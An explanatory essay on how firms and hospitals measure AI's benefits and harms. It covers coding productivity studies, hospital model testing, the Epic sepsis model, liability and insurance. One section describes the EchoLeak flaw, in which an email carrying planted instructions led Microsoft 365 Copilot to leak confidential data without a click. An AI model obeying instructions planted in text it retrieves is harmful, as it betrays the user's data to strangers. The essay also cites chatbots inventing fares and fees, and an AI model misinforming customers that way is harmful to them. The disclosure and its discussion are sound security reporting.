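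By late 2026 there was stronger evidence that AI speeds up at least some programming and research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks. Anthropic, as an AI developer, is not a typical buyer, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

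Users' own estimates are still doubtful. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. Speed and value can differ because someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though nobody much needed it. A pilot that measures hours saved would count the whole week as a gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group.

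Analysing records of people's work with AI doesn't fully solve this. METR (2026) used AI to estimate how long seven of its staff would have needed for the same tasks without AI's help. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with AI, and METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

A firm that buys a programming assistant today will probably benefit, but asking its programmers is a poor way to find out how much. A randomised comparison is better, but it is becoming harder to run. Once staff refuse to work without a tool, the firm loses its comparison group, which it would also need to detect many of the tool's harms.

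### More code and longer reviews

Even accurate measurements can exaggerate the benefit if they cover only one stage of the work. Chen and Stratton used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI programming tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, led firms' programmers to write 30% more lines of code. But the number of finished pieces of work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

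Another study, by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, found a similar pattern. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and software releases by 30%. Releases to popular app stores also rose, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. A supplier could therefore honestly quote a buyer any of these figures, and the largest would usually be the least accurate guide to what customers receive.

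Some of the missing output was held up in code review, where a colleague checks new code before the firm uses it. Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers commented more and sent back a larger share of the changes. This is partly reassuring, because reviewers were catching problems. But a manager could also improve the figures by cutting reviews, which is dangerous because the firm would release more software immediately and customers would find the faults later.

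Some evidence suggests that more faults are getting through. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes Faros AI data on 22,000 developers in which bugs per developer and incidents per code submission grew several times faster than individual productivity. Faros AI sells software for monitoring programming teams, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. Chen and Stratton's data also came from a company that sells such software, although that company did not review their scientific conclusions. Their records end in March 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

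### How many hospitals test their models

Hospitals have more reason than most companies to look for harm. In 2025 Nong and colleagues published a survey study in *Health Affairs* of hospitals' use of predictive models, which estimate things like a patient's risk of deteriorating. About 65% of American hospitals used them, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Of those hospitals, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and only 44% for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients.

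Testing has since become more common. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals evaluating all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share evaluating them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. Hospitals reported these figures themselves, and either a thorough study or a quick look at a spreadsheet could count as an evaluation.

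Accuracy also doesn't establish either benefit or safety. A model can correctly predict which patients will deteriorate without changing their care. Some bias checks would also have missed the unfairness that Obermeyer and colleagues found, because the hospital would have had to compare the scores with how ill the patients were, not with what their care cost.

Adoption may be outpacing these checks. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. An earlier survey found 32% in 2024, but it seems to have counted only AI built into the hospital's patient records system. By that measure, the 2025 figure is 61%, still nearly double. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations, at 73% of hospitals. The paper does not report how many hospitals tested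 these tools.

Much of the AI that hospitals use comes from the company that supplies their records system. Hospitals that used AI from that company reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than other hospitals using AI, after adjustment for size, finances and other differences. When a new feature appears in software a hospital already owns, staff may start using it without a pilot or a separate contract.

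Poorer hospitals are the least able to check AI before they buy it. Nong told the University of Minnesota that many better-funded hospitals can design models for their own patients and evaluate them in-house, while others buy models "off the shelf". If a proper local evaluation costs $100,000, a hospital group with 200,000 admissions a year pays 50 cents per admission, while a rural hospital with 2,000 pays $50.

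### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% rise in deaths, so hospitals had good reason to want an early warning. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose records software runs in about half of American hospitals, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

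Independent researchers then found that the Epic sepsis model performed poorly. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites research on hospitalised patients in which the model, at its standard setting, identified only 33% of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis, so about seven in eight alarms were false. Wong and colleagues had drawn attention to the problem in 2021 with a study at the University of Michigan.

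One likely reason was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so an alarm that follows the order can be correct without giving the doctor any new information. A hospital that measured only how often the alarms were right would have credited the model with detecting infections that doctors already suspected.

The alarms may have done some good despite the model's poor accuracy, since catching even a third of cases sooner could save lives. But a payer that demanded proof of fewer deaths or faster treatment would have asked for a trial before hundreds of hospitals started using the model. This benefit requirement would have led to scrutiny of a product that no effective safety check had stopped. It might also have spared nurses many false alarms, which take their attention away from other patients.

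In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital can tune on its own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. At every site, it was better than the first version at separating patients with sepsis from those without. The probability that it scored a patient with sepsis higher than one without was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version. Random guessing would get 0.5.

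The results still varied a great deal. Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Among every 1,000 visits, the alarm would catch about 25 of 41 cases at the University of Michigan, with around 160 false alarms, and 11 of 18 cases at MetroHealth in Cleveland, with about 40 false alarms. The score that triggered it had to be 14 in Michigan and 35 in Cleveland. A hospital that copied another's setting could easily miss patients or overwhelm its nurses, so tests elsewhere can only partly replace local ones.

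The choice of measure also matters. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many studies assess it once per patient. A nurse has to decide how to respond to the current score. When Wong and colleagues tested how well individual scores predicted sepsis in the next four hours, the range fell to between 0.75 and 0.86.

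In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. The study did not examine whether the new version reduces deaths, so hospitals have widely adopted both versions on evidence that would not meet a real requirement to prove benefit.

### A flaw that no productivity pilot would find

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that British civil servants had tried. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions written for the AI. If the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and pass confidential information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click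 on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

A pilot measuring time saved would have produced the same result with or without the flaw, unless someone attacked the company during the pilot. The access to emails and files that made Copilot useful also made the attack possible. A security questionnaire would probably not have revealed the flaw either, because Microsoft could truthfully have described strong encryption and careful staff, while the flaw was in how the assistant treated text from strangers. Specialists found it by trying to make the product misbehave.

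Few buyers could attack a product themselves to find its flaws, but they can ask whether independent specialists have done so and what they found. Buyers can also limit the damage from undiscovered flaws. A company might start by denying an AI assistant access to its payroll and legal files, though this would make the assistant less useful.

### What could make buyers look for harm

Liability gives a buyer a reason to check an AI system for possible harms when an injured person can identify the harm and prove who caused it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because the chatbot on its website had misinformed him about bereavement fares. He knew that the airline had refused him the discount, and he had a screenshot of the conversation. An applicant whom a screening system ranks 600th out of 1,000 usually has no comparable evidence.

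Insurers can require precautions before anyone is hurt. Hartford Steam Boiler, an American insurer founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered because explosions cost it money. An insurer could also ask a hospital for local test results for an AI tool, and charge more if the hospital has none. But to set the price, it needs to know how often AI tools cause losses, and there isn't much claims history yet. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies. A large company without cover has more reason to be careful because it will pay for its own mistakes, but a small one may go bankrupt and leave the people it harmed with little compensation.

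Buyers can check certificates easily, but a certificate may not cover the product's safety. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for assessing risk. An auditor can certify a supplier under it without testing whether the phone company's assistant quotes cancellation fees that don't exist.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, may be the most promising source of pressure on them. In September 2025 it issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals assess tools for risk and bias, monitor them in use and report safety problems confidentially. A hospital that followed it would have had a good chance of noticing the first sepsis model's false alarms. But the guidance is voluntary. The Joint Commission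 could exert far more pressure by making local testing a condition of accreditation, because Medicare pays only hospitals that pass inspection by a state agency or an approved accreditor. The commission would then have to help small hospitals pay for the testing, or some would give up useful tools.

### Do firms already bear enough of the cost?

Some people will see no need to require companies to check more carefully for harm, because a company that buys a bad product already loses money, customers and reputation. This argument is fairly convincing when the harm affects the buyer. If AI-written code crashes the phone company's website, the company loses sales within minutes and will want to know why. It also has strong reasons to worry about leaks of its own secrets, and it can judge better than a regulator how much protection is worth paying for.

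The argument fails for the invented cancellation fee. Suppose 5,000 customers each pay $100 they don't owe, and one in 20 notices and gets a refund. The company keeps $475,000. Checking the assistant's answers would have cost $60,000 and ended this income, so a check makes financial sense only if the company expects lawsuits, fines and lost business to cost more than $535,000. Most managers would not knowingly cheat their customers, but a manager who hasn't checked doesn't know whether the assistant is inventing fees, and nothing in the accounts would prompt a check.

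Competition won't necessarily correct this, because customers can't leave over a mistake they haven't noticed. A rival that pays for checks has higher costs and gains no selling point unless it can show customers the difference. Larger penalties would help where victims or regulators eventually discover the harm. When discovery is unlikely, as with the job applicant ranked 600th, a rule requiring the check itself would help more, because it doesn't depend on the victim finding out.
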